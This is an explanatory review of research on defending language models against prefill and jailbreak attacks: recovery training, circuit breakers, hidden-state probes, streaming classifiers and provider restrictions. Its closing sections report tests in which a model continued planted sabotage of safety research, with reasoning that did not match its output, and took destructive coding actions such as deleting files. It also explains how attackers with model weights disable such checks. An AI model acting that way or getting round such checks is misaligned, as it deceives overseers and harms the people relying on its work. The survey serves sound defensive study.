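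Repeated sampling also made the defence less effective. When Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per request without any attack, the backtracking Llama model gave at least one unsafe answer for 16% of requests, compared with 66% for the model without backtracking.

All these results assume that an attacker can't write the reset token in a prompt or change its probability. A company that hosts the model can enforce this, but not once people run their own copies, because they can lower the token's logit or read the text that the software would have deleted.

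Later methods deleted less text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes replacing only the unsafe passage, to avoid discarding pages of good text because of one sentence. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, trained models to state the kind of violation and how many of the preceding tokens to delete. They made the supervised examples by inserting harmful passages into the model's own safe answers. They then used reinforcement learning, with a judge model assessing what the user would see after any deletions.

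Without the defence, inserting harmful material partway through an answer succeeded 68% to 81% of the time on small Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. Supervised training alone reduced this to between 3% and 6%, and adding reinforcement learning made no clear difference. Harmful requests made without an attack succeeded 14% to 17% of the time after supervised training and 1% to 2% after both stages. The supervised examples closely matched the insertion attack, so the benefit of reinforcement learning showed only on requests made without an attack.

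The method took about 800 GPU hours per model, and the trained models scored within about half a point of the originals on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. When the judge used in training was right 82% of the time instead of about 98%, the failure rate on ordinary harmful requests rose to only 2% to 4%.

Sel and colleagues also tried the adapted version of GCG, which succeeded 4.7% of the time on AdvBench and 4.3% on HEx-PHI, no more often than ordinary GCG. The size of the improvement over an undefended model is less certain, because the four baseline rates in that part of the study may describe a different model from the defended one. Those rates, for GCG and for changes to the sampling settings, are identical to the ones Qi and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

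Another experiment blocked the deletion tokens, which roughly simulates what someone with the weights could do. The failure rate on ordinary harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the original model's 24%. Most of the protection therefore came from deleting harmful text after writing it. Training encouraged this, because a harmful passage followed by a successful correction received the same reward as an answer that was safe throughout.

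### Changing the internal representations

Representation rerouting, the main version of circuit breakers, trains the model to move the hidden states behind harmful text away from those that would normally lead to a harmful continuation. The change applies whenever such states arise, so it should work at any point in an answer, and it doesn't depend on the model refusing.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports that rerouting stopped more attacks than probes did. Probes are small classifiers that read the hidden states during generation. The attackers in the probe tests did not know about the probes, and an informed attack would have been harder to stop.

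Later tests found that circuit breakers help but can be overcome. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) uses a model that writes large numbers of adversarial strings. With up to 200 attempts per request, it broke a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10 of 520 AdvBench requests and on none of 100 in another set. That model was optimised against the unprotected Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the attack was not designed around the defence.

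In the comparison by Sel and colleagues, attacks that placed harmful material partway through an answer succeeded 13% to 18% of the time against models protected by circuit breakers, far less often than against undefended models. Ordinary harmful requests still succeeded 17% to 21% of the time, compared with 24% to 28% without the defence. The protected models also wrote incoherent text when the defence took effect.

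Combined attacks were more successful. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) tested 50 AdvBench requests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct protected by circuit breakers. The circuit breakers made an attack through the output format less successful, with no apparent loss of usefulness, but they were not enough when the attacker also disguised the request. The paper's explanation is that the disguise keeps the usual harmful hidden states from forming, so the circuit breakers have nothing to reroute, and the required format then makes the model commit to harmful content step by step.

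Attackers who have the weights can also use other methods. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) cites 2024 work by Schwinn and Geisler that broke circuit breakers by altering the numerical representation of each request. Emulated disalignment also got past circuit breakers in the JULI experiments.

The benefit also depends on the model. Ma and colleagues tested X-Boundary, another defence that acts on representations, against their conversation attacks. The average safety score was 86.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 64.6% for Qwen3-8B, even though both models refused about half of the harmless requests in XSB.

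### Examples in the prompt

Instead of retraining a model, a developer can put examples of the desired behaviour in its prompt. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of example. In one, the assistant refused a harmful request at once. In the other, it began to agree, then switched to a refusal with a word such as "however".

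With six forced tokens, prefills succeeded on 91.3% of AdvBench requests against Vicuna-13B, as scored by a model judge. Examples of immediate refusal reduced the rate only to 86.0%, probably because a forced opening rules out an immediate refusal. A varied set of "however" examples, which turn from compliance to refusal, reduced it to 4.0%. These examples worked much less well on Mistral-7B, which still gave harmful answers 63.1% of the time, and on a broader set of requests, where Vicuna-13B did so 49.1% of the time.

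Combining the prefill with a prompt attack also removed most of the benefit. With the "however" examples, the prefill alone succeeded on 10% of a smaller set of requests to Vicuna-7B. When Xue and colleagues added one of three known jailbreak prompts, the success rate rose to between 72% and 78%.

Most of the models also began to refuse many harmless requests, and larger models were no better. The examples therefore seem to have taught the models to switch to a refusal, but not to judge well when to do so. The defence could still help a company that hosts a model and accepts prefills, but people who run their own copies can delete the examples.

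### After further fine-tuning

Anyone who can download a model can also retrain it, and a company may do so for harmless reasons. To test whether the effect of recovery training survives this, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one with recovery training and one without. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning, without a forced opening.

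| Later fine-tuning data | Original model | Recovery-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 79.5 | 53.9 |
| Harmful examples with a secret trigger, trigger present | 90.9 | 80.0 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.8 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 0.9 |

Recovery training prevented most of the accidental damage from harmless data, but attacks still succeeded more than half the time after deliberate retraining. These tests used ordinary requests, so they don't show whether the model still resisted prefills. When the model was retrained on the 100 harmful examples, recovery training added nothing to the fine-tuning penalty described earlier, which protects the first few tokens. Attacks succeeded 5.2% of the time with both defences and 4.6% with the penalty alone.

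Circuit breakers resisted retraining better in the unusual setting of *Reference-Grafting*, which studies models that hide an ability unless the user gives a password. After circuit-breaker training, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance. But the model still had the ability. The effect of the circuit-breaker training was stored in a small set of added weights, and switching them off returned the model to its earlier state, in which a simple change to its hidden states had recovered 99% of the hidden performance.

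## Trials of checks that run during generation

Recovery training teaches a model to stop a harmful answer by itself. A company that hosts a model can also check each answer during generation and cut it off when it turns harmful. The checker can be the same model, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, or a separate model trained for moderation. Some of these checks caught nearly every attack in tests, but few of the tests involved an attacker trying to fool the check.

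### Restarting the assistant's turn

*Any-Depth Alignment*, the 2025 paper that introduced the deep-prefill test, proposes a check that needs no further training of the model. Safety training teaches a model to refuse immediately after the assistant header, so Zhang and colleagues insert the header again partway through an answer:

1. The model writes normally for a set number of tokens, such as 100.
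2. The software makes a side copy of the conversation, including the unfinished answer, and adds the assistant header to the end.
3. In the side copy, the model writes up to 20 tokens as if it were starting a new turn.
4. If those tokens contain a refusal phrase, the software stops the main answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the side copy and the main answer continues.

Copying is cheap because the software reuses the calculations it has already stored for the text so far.

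A second version replaces steps 3 and 4 with a linear probe. The model processes the header but writes nothing, and the software reads the hidden state h at one of the header's tokens, often the one that names the assistant's role. The probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ is the logistic function and the weights w and b come from labelled examples. If p is above a threshold, the software stops the answer.

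The probe needs access to hidden states, which Claude Sonnet 4's interface doesn't provide. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested only the short-continuation version on that model, using an extra message to imitate the header. This version restored the refusal rate to at least 90% at every depth up to 2,500 tokens.

### What the header's hidden states contain

To train the probes, Zhang and colleagues collected about 33,000 answers, a third of them harmful. They cut each answer to 500 tokens and inserted the header every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 hidden states for training and 60,000 for validation. The probes classified more than 99.5% of the validation examples correctly in every model family they tried. Probes that read the last token of the answer instead of the header did consistently worse. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the harmful and harmless cases overlapped right after the request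 and separated as the answer grew longer.

Other work also suggests that models still largely recognise harm after a prefill. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that models represent a request as harmful just as strongly when a prefill makes them comply as when they refuse. Yang and colleagues tracked the harm and refusal signals through the forced text. The refusal signal fell to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harm signal weakened but stayed detectable.

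The probe may also have learned partly to recognise one model's style. According to the paper's appendix, a jailbroken GPT model wrote both the harmful training answers and the harmful text in the deep-prefill tests, while the harmless answers came from public collections. Style can't explain all of the probe's success, because the published probes still worked when Yang and colleagues used 500-token prefills from a different model. Attacks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 2.5% on Qwen3-8B, compared with more than 80% without a defence.

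### Results after 500 harmful tokens

Zhang and colleagues compared several defences on Gemma-2-9b-it. In self-reflection, the software asks the model whether its previous response was harmful. Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian 3.3 are separate guard models from Meta and IBM. XSTest contains harmless requests with alarming words.

| Defence | Harmful answers stopped, AdvBench (%) | Harmless XSTest requests flagged (%) |
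|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | – |
| Recovery training | 58.1 | – |
| Self-reflection | 99.2 | 20.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6 | 1.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6 | 8.6 |
| Header and short continuation | 90.8 | 6.2 |
| Header and probe | 100 | 0.4 |

The guards and the probe had an easier task than the recovery-trained model. They only had to recognise 500 tokens of harmful text as harmful, while the model had to break off and refuse within 50 tokens. The last column counts only what the checks flagged, but Gemma itself refused 14.0% of the XSTest requests, so a user could encounter refusals from both.

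Self-reflection did better than the short continuation here, but it failed on reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues think the check is too brief for these models, which need to write at length before they produce a good answer. Self-reflection was also unreliable on some ordinary chat models. The next table gives the average success rate, in percent, of four prompt attacks on 50 AdvBench requests.

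| Model | No defence | Self-reflection | Header and short continuation | Header and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 76.5 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.0 | 62.5 | 31.5 | 5.0 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 98.0 | 35.0 | 60.0 | 2.0 |

Self-reflection and the short continuation both depend on the model writing an objection, and the Qwen and Ministral models often didn't write one. The probe still worked on them, which suggests that their hidden states contained evidence of harm that did not appear in their output.

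### False alarms in later tests

The probe's low false-alarm rate has held up less well than its ability to stop attacks. Yang and colleagues tested it on four models, using their own probes for the two newest. They used the trained classifier WildGuard and the chat model DeepSeek-Flash as judges to measure how often the models refused harmless XSTest requests. The figures are percentages.

| Model | No defence, WildGuard | Probe, WildGuard | No defence, DeepSeek | Probe, DeepSeek |
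|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.6 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 | 21.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0 | 40.8 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0 | 60.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 |

The judges may disagree because a false alarm can cut off a helpful answer partway. One judge might count the fragment as a refusal and the other as an attempt to help, though it would serve the user poorly either way. On 100 problems from MATH-500, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 92% to 80% with the probe, which is consistent with the software stopping some answers before the model reached the result.

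Yang and colleagues also found high over-refusal for the short-continuation version, between 25.6% and 48.0% on XSTest, measured with WildGuard. But they searched for a broader list of refusal phrases when testing harmless requests than when testing harmful ones, so their over-refusal and attack results come from different settings of the defence. The official list would probably have produced fewer false alarms.

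### The cost of regular checks

Suppose the software checks a 1,000-token answer every 100 tokens. Ten 20-token continuations add 200 tokens, or 20%, to what the model writes. Each probe check takes about as much computation as one extra token, so ten checks add roughly 1%. Checking every 25 tokens, as Zhang and colleagues did in their prompt-attack tests, would raise the overhead to 80% for continuations and 4% for the probe.

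False alarms also add up. If each check wrongly flags a harmless answer 0.1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an answer is about 3.9% with 40 checks and about 9.5% with 100, as in a 10,000-token reasoning trace. In practice, errors probably cluster in answers on sensitive subjects, so fewer answers are interrupted overall, but the interruptions fall more heavily on people who ask about those subjects.

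A classifier that judges every token has the same problem on a larger scale. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per token, it would wrongly stop 63% of harmless 1,000-token answers if its errors were independent. Streaming classifiers therefore usually combine evidence from several tokens. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), for example, stops an answer when one token has a harm probability of at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens reach 0.70.

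### Text that reaches the user between checks

If a service checks the output every 100 tokens but shows text as soon as the model writes it, users can see up to 100 tokens of harmful text before the next check, which is enough for several steps of a procedure. The average is about 50 tokens if the harmful text is equally likely to begin anywhere in the interval. A few more tokens may appear while the check runs, and another 100 can follow if the check misses the harm.

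The service can prevent this by holding text back until it has passed a check. At 50 tokens per second, a 100-token buffer delays the first visible words by two seconds. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most dangerous subjects. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each token before releasing it, because a check at the end of every chunk can come too late. Some harmful text may still get out, since a detector may need several tokens to recognise harm. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), for example, stops an answer only after a preset number of tokens have looked harmful.

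### Guard models and streaming classifiers

Most guard models classify finished answers. A service could run one repeatedly during generation, but rereading the whole text takes more computation as the answer grows. Zhang and colleagues measured nearly 500 milliseconds for a guard model to check a 10,000-token answer, compared with about 25 milliseconds for their probe. Streaming classifiers avoid rereading by reusing their calculations from earlier tokens. When HaloGuard 2.0 monitors 64 answers at once on a single high-end processor, it takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer.

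Guards are somewhat less accurate when they judge an answer before it is complete. Lenin and colleagues compare guards by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over six benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scores 83.6 when it checks complete answers and 81.0 when it checks them as they are generated. Llama Guard 4, which checks complete answers, scores 68.9.

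HaloGuard 2.0, a classifier with only 0.8 billion parameters, scores 83.6 while streaming. That score is probably too high, because Lenin and colleagues used the classifier's mistakes on the same six benchmarks to design further training examples, and also chose its thresholds on those benchmarks. Choosing the thresholds on one half and testing on the other gave 83.3, but this doesn't correct for the added training examples. Even with these advantages, the classifier missed 19.5% of harmful answers and flagged 14.3% of harmless ones.

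An early version of the classifier had mostly learned to classify the request instead of the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested it on 332 pairs of answers to the same request, where one answer stayed harmless and the other turned harmful partway through. The classifier flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. On the harmful answers, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. This was likely because only 2.2% of the harmful answers in its training data began harmlessly.

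Adding matched pairs to the training data helped, but only when the same model wrote both answers. In an earlier attempt, where the two answers in a pair had different writers, accuracy on similar pairs rose to 88% but the benchmark average rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think the classifier had partly learned to tell the writers apart. The header probe could have learned a similar shortcut from its training data.

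An ordinary prefill attack leaves the harmful request visible, so a filter that checks only requests could block it, but it would also block safe answers to alarming questions. Checking the answer matters more when the request is disguised or the harm develops gradually.

Anthropic's system examines both the request and the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that monitors every conversation and a separate classifier that examines the suspicious ones. The classifier reads the answer together with the request, since an answer in code words can look harmless alone. For those conversations, the system combines the two logits:

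z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the refusal rate was 0.05%. The system uses about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run an earlier version of the classifier on all traffic.

This probe reads the model's ordinary tokens, which Zhang and colleagues found less informative than the header. But it combines hidden states from every layer and smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues probed one layer at one token. The header's advantage might shrink or disappear with a probe that uses more of the available evidence, but neither paper compares the two designs.

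### Defences that alter the writing itself

Decoding-based defences change the probabilities of tokens instead of waiting to stop an answer. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes one called Immune, which gives each candidate token y the score

S(y) = log p(y) + λR(y),

where p is the model's probability, R is a safety score from another model, and λ sets how much safety counts. Suppose that after a forced opening the harmful token has a probability of 95% and the refusing token 1%. The gap in log-probability is about 4.6, so λ times the difference in safety scores must exceed 4.6 before the refusing token wins. A stronger prefill widens the gap, and raising λ to match it risks distorting harmless answers.

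Other methods get the correction by comparing two sets of predictions from the same model. According to *TERM* (2026), a defence called ROSE uses a prompt that encourages unsafe behaviour and suppresses the tokens that prompt favours. These methods can take a lot of computation. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) notes that most defences that adjust probabilities need fine-tuning and at least one pass through the model for every token.

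Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, revise the logits of the whole answer at once, following the gradient of a reward model. They argue that this can undo a harmful beginning, which token-by-token methods cannot change. On AdvBench, their method improved on the next-best one by up to 78%. Most of the possible gain was on base models with little safety training. A 1-billion-parameter base model fine-tuned to follow instructions gave harmful answers to 66% of requests, and choosing the best of 64 answers reduced this only to 44%. The official chat version of the same size started at 0.8%, so it had almost no room to improve.

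There is better evidence that the hidden-state defence of Yang and colleagues works against prefills. It restores the refusal signal when a prefill weakens it. With this defence, attacks using 500-token prefills succeeded at most 2.5% of the time on three models and 11.5% on Qwen3-8B. Over-refusal on XSTest, measured with WildGuard, rose by no more than four percentage points. On Gemma 4, however, pushing the hidden states in random directions stopped the attacks almost as well, so part of the effect there may come from disrupting the model rather than restoring its refusal.

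### Attackers who target the check

Zhang and colleagues did not test their probe against attacks designed to evade it. Their prompt attacks targeted the model, and they wrote the prefills without regard to the probe. An attacker who could read the hidden states might search for harmful text that keeps the probe's score low, much as the adapted GCG attack searched for strings that prevented a reset. Yang and colleagues didn't include such an attack in their retests either.

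One of the fine-tuning experiments suggests that the probe is less stable than its prefill results imply. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, it still caught more than 99% of 100-token prefills on Gemma-2-9b-it. But the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack not designed to avoid the probe, rose from 2% to 34% when the check used the original weights, and to 44% when it used the fine-tuned weights.

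The strongest test of a system containing a probe comes from Cunningham and colleagues. People spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past Anthropic's combined system with prompts, and could change their approach when it refused. They found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous system. No single technique got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The lower rate of discovery could be due to chance, because a single find is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, and the old system's rate was 0.019. The trial tested the probe and classifier together, so it doesn't show how well the probe would work alone.

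Google DeepMind's results are less encouraging, though they concern probes applied to requests rather than answers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite requests for help with cyberattacks as stories. Their chosen probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 20.7%. These were single rewrites made without feedback from the detector, so a persistent attacker could probably do better. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

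They also found that a probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99.1% of harmful requests in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Their chosen probe, which takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3.0%. A probe that averages over a long answer could fail in the same way.

### Who controls the check

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch off all these defences, just as they can switch off a filter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their method for services whose operator controls generation, including a company that offers an open-weight model to its own users, who can't switch the check off.

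Checks during generation would be useful even on a hosted service that accepts no prefills. They would help against prompt attacks, and against answers that turn harmful without anyone inserting text into them.

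## Evidence from deployed systems

Some of the largest hosted services no longer accept prefills. A company can block prefill attacks without retraining its model by having its servers reject any request that includes a prefill. Companies announce such changes in their documentation, sometimes with a reason, and some publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These policies and the tests companies choose to run can't show how often attackers used a feature before it was removed.

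### Prefills on Claude models

In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefills for skipping introductions, enforcing data formats such as JSON and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Even then, Anthropic didn't allow them in extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, doesn't accept prefills. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) mention this in one sentence and give no reason. ProAndMax, a developer, complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that there had been no deprecation period, so existing programs stopped working.

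Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that public access to prefills ended because newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of them unnecessary. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 treats prefills as a possible means of misuse, and calls prefilling an unfinished turn "more powerful" than inserting a complete one. Anthropic also told the model that scored its safety tests that bad behaviour after an unfinished-turn prefill did not create an opportunity for real-world misuse, because the public could no longer use the technique. Anthropic therefore knew that the change closed a route of attack, but neither document gives this as a reason for it.

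The restriction on prefills covers the 4.6 generation and everything newer. Older models still accept them, but there are fewer of these models each year. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August. Retired models can remain available elsewhere, as Claude Haiku 3.5 did through Amazon's and Google's cloud services after Anthropic withdrew it from its own interface.

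Developers can still insert complete messages in Claude's name elsewhere in a conversation. This gives an attacker less control, probably because Claude then starts a new turn right after the assistant header instead of completing a half-finished sentence.

### Sampling settings

Anthropic has restricted sampling settings more gradually. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, accepted a custom temperature or top-p threshold, but not both, according to Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.7, launched in April 2026, rejects any request that changes the temperature, top-k or top-p from its default, and so do Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. On 20 August, Anthropic released version 1.0 of its Python library, which drops all three settings.

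The library only helps programmers write requests, so it matters less than the servers, which accept or reject the settings. Some models still accept these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn in a November entry that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the company's watermark if the request changes them. That model already rejects prefills.

The release notes give no reason for the restriction on sampling settings. The restriction blocks attacks that rely on unusual settings, but an attacker can still send the same request many times with the default settings.

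### The check on earlier messages

Claude's API returns the model's reasoning to developers as encrypted blocks, which they send back with the rest of the conversation at each turn. With Claude Fable 5.1, launched on 1 September 2026, Anthropic began to check that nothing before a block has changed. The check covers earlier messages, the developer's standing instructions and the model's tool list. If any of these has changed, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed.

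Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the check as protection against distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print a reasoning block by editing the conversation before it. On Claude Fable 5.1, the check applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic found that distillation-related abuse was most concentrated among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, launched on 9 November, it applies to every account.

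The check would make a poor jailbreak defence. It tests whether the earlier text has changed, not whether it is harmful, and a developer who lets the blocks be removed can still edit the conversation. It also creates work for honest developers, who may need to rewrite programs that summarise old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a conversation.

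### OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek

Brůna and colleagues compared the interfaces of four companies in 2026, alongside their experiments on injected reasoning.

| Interface | Accepts a prefilled answer | Accepts edited reasoning | Safety filter on by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | No | Not compared |
| Google, Gemini 3, native | No | No | No |
| Google, Gemini 3, OpenAI-compatible | Yes | No | No |
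| DeepSeek V4 | Yes | Yes | Undocumented |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

OpenAI's interfaces ignore any answer text that the user supplies and start a fresh response. This blocks the attack at the interface but does not show how OpenAI's models would react to a prefill. Brůna and colleagues did not test any of these models.

Google had stopped accepting prefills through its main interface for Gemini 3. But a second interface, which lets programs written for OpenAI's models run on Gemini, still accepted them, and the researchers used it for their attacks. They reported the problem to the affected providers on 20 May 2026, and Google may have blocked prefills on the second interface since then. A restriction protects a model only if the provider applies it to every interface to that model.

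Brůna and colleagues also separate the harmful opening from the means of delivering it. An attacker who can't use a prefill might try a system prompt that dictates the form of the answer, a series of examples that sets a pattern, or a feature that adjusts logits. With some of these methods the attacker can only request a certain opening, which gives less control than a prefill, but a provider that removes prefills still has to consider them.

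### What Claude's system cards report

Anthropic tests new models with an automated audit. An investigator model probes the new model in simulated scenarios, and another model scores the transcripts. One measure, full-turn prefill susceptibility, rates how badly the new model behaves after the investigator has inserted complete harmful turns into the conversation as if the new model had written them. The 2026 prefill studies instead forced the opening of an answer and left the model to continue it.

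Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a weakness on this measure. The two models have the same weights. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use, and some of these are removed in Mythos 5, which is for vetted partners. The main audit tested Mythos 5 in about 2,900 investigations, covering roughly 1,450 scenarios with two investigators.

Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to prefill attacks as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and more susceptible than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an earlier invitation-only model. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 "somewhat more vulnerable" to these attacks than other recent Claude models, but doesn't consider the behaviour entirely new or actively dangerous. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6.

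These scores are useful mainly for comparing models. They are averages, on a scale of 1 to 10, over a deliberately varied set of scenarios, so they don't measure the chance that an attack will succeed. Scores from different system cards aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic revises its scoring criteria with each generation of models.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave an early version of Mythos 5 the role of an AI agent doing safety research inside an AI company. In tests where the agent's history already contained actions that sabotaged the research, Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

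When the history contained no sabotage, Mythos 5 never started any. This matches the pattern in the prefill experiments and shows why a developer might study forced text even after ending public access to prefills. The institute points out that an agent could begin to misbehave for other reasons, such as a user whose bad intentions become clear only later, and then continue. One misbehaving copy of a model could also spread its behaviour by writing text that other copies continue.

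The size of the gap is uncertain because the institute's published summary gives no sample sizes. The institute also found that when the planted history included reasoning and Mythos 5 continued the sabotage, the model's own reasoning didn't match its output in 69% of cases. The rate was 68% for Mythos Preview, 15% for Opus 4.7 and 0% for Opus 4.8. These figures cover only runs in which a model continued the sabotage. Such runs were rare for the three older models, so the comparison may depend on very few of them. All the models could also distinguish the tests from real use when asked, and some of the difference between the models may come from prefill awareness.

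Anthropic ran another continuation test on coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session off just before the destructive action and let different models continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 was destructive about as often as Mythos Preview and more often than Opus 4.8, though destructive behaviour was rare for all of them. In earlier tests, models had been more likely to act destructively when continuing their own sessions. Anthropic attributes this to how it chose the sessions, since it had picked them because the model that produced them had misbehaved. For this test, it therefore used sessions from several models and averaged the results.

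A smaller audit tested Fable 5 with its safeguards switched on, in about 440 investigations designed to elicit misuse. Anthropic found it less susceptible to misuse overall than Opus 4.8 or other recent models. In more than half of the conversations, classifiers outside the model passed at least one request to Opus 4.8. The safeguards therefore seem to account for much of the improvement, and the result doesn't show that the underlying model resists prefills any better. Anthropic runs these classifiers on requests and during generation, so they are also an example of streaming classifiers in commercial use.

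### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models can't rely on interface limits. Brůna and colleagues tested only one such model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. DeepSeek could stop accepting prefills and edited reasoning from its own customers, but that wouldn't affect anyone who runs a downloaded copy. Other companies that host the model would also decide for themselves whether to accept prefills.

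Anthropic can retire an old model by making it unavailable through its interface, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A weakness found after release stays in those copies unless their users replace them.

A system card for an open-weight model would need to report how the model behaves after an unfinished-turn prefill, because anyone running the model can use the technique. Anthropic could reasonably leave prefill out of most of its misuse scores for Opus 4.6, since the public can't use it on that model. The best available figures for open-weight models come from outside researchers such as Struppek and colleagues.

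### What developers and researchers have lost

Most prefills had ordinary uses. Anthropic lists five and suggests a replacement for each.

| Former use of prefills | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Enforcing a format | Structured outputs, which hold the answer to a set schema |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction to answer directly |
| Getting past unnecessary refusals | Clear prompting, since newer models refuse more appropriately |
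| Continuing an interrupted answer | A user message that quotes the end of the answer and asks Claude to continue |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's turn |

Only structured outputs give the programmer firm control. The other options mostly rely on Claude following an instruction, as does ProAndMax's workaround, which turns a prefill into an instruction to begin with the same words. Weaker control matters little when the result is an unwanted introduction, which a program can delete, but it matters more when an interrupted answer has to continue exactly where it stopped.

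In the third use in the table, a programmer forces an agreeable opening to get past a needless refusal. An attacker who wants harmful instructions sends the same kind of request. A provider that still allows prefills must therefore judge each request by its content, which is harder than rejecting every request that contains a prefill.

Structured outputs may also leave some risk, since Zhang, Lu and Li used a similar feature to obtain malicious code. A data schema with a free-text field lets the model refuse, so it should be safer than a grammar that allows only code. Providers should still test whether a stricter schema makes refusal impossible.

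Safety researchers have lost more than most developers from the removal of prefills. Anthropic kept unfinished-turn prefills for its own automated auditor because they help to draw out how the model describes itself. The UK AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos 5, including its full reasoning and token probabilities that the public interface doesn't provide. Researchers without special access can't repeat the experiments of Brůna and colleagues on Claude Opus 4.6 or anything newer, though they can apply to Anthropic for access to some of its retired models. Removing prefills has probably made the service safer, but it has made it harder for outsiders to test whether newer Claude models resist them as well as Haiku 4.5 did.
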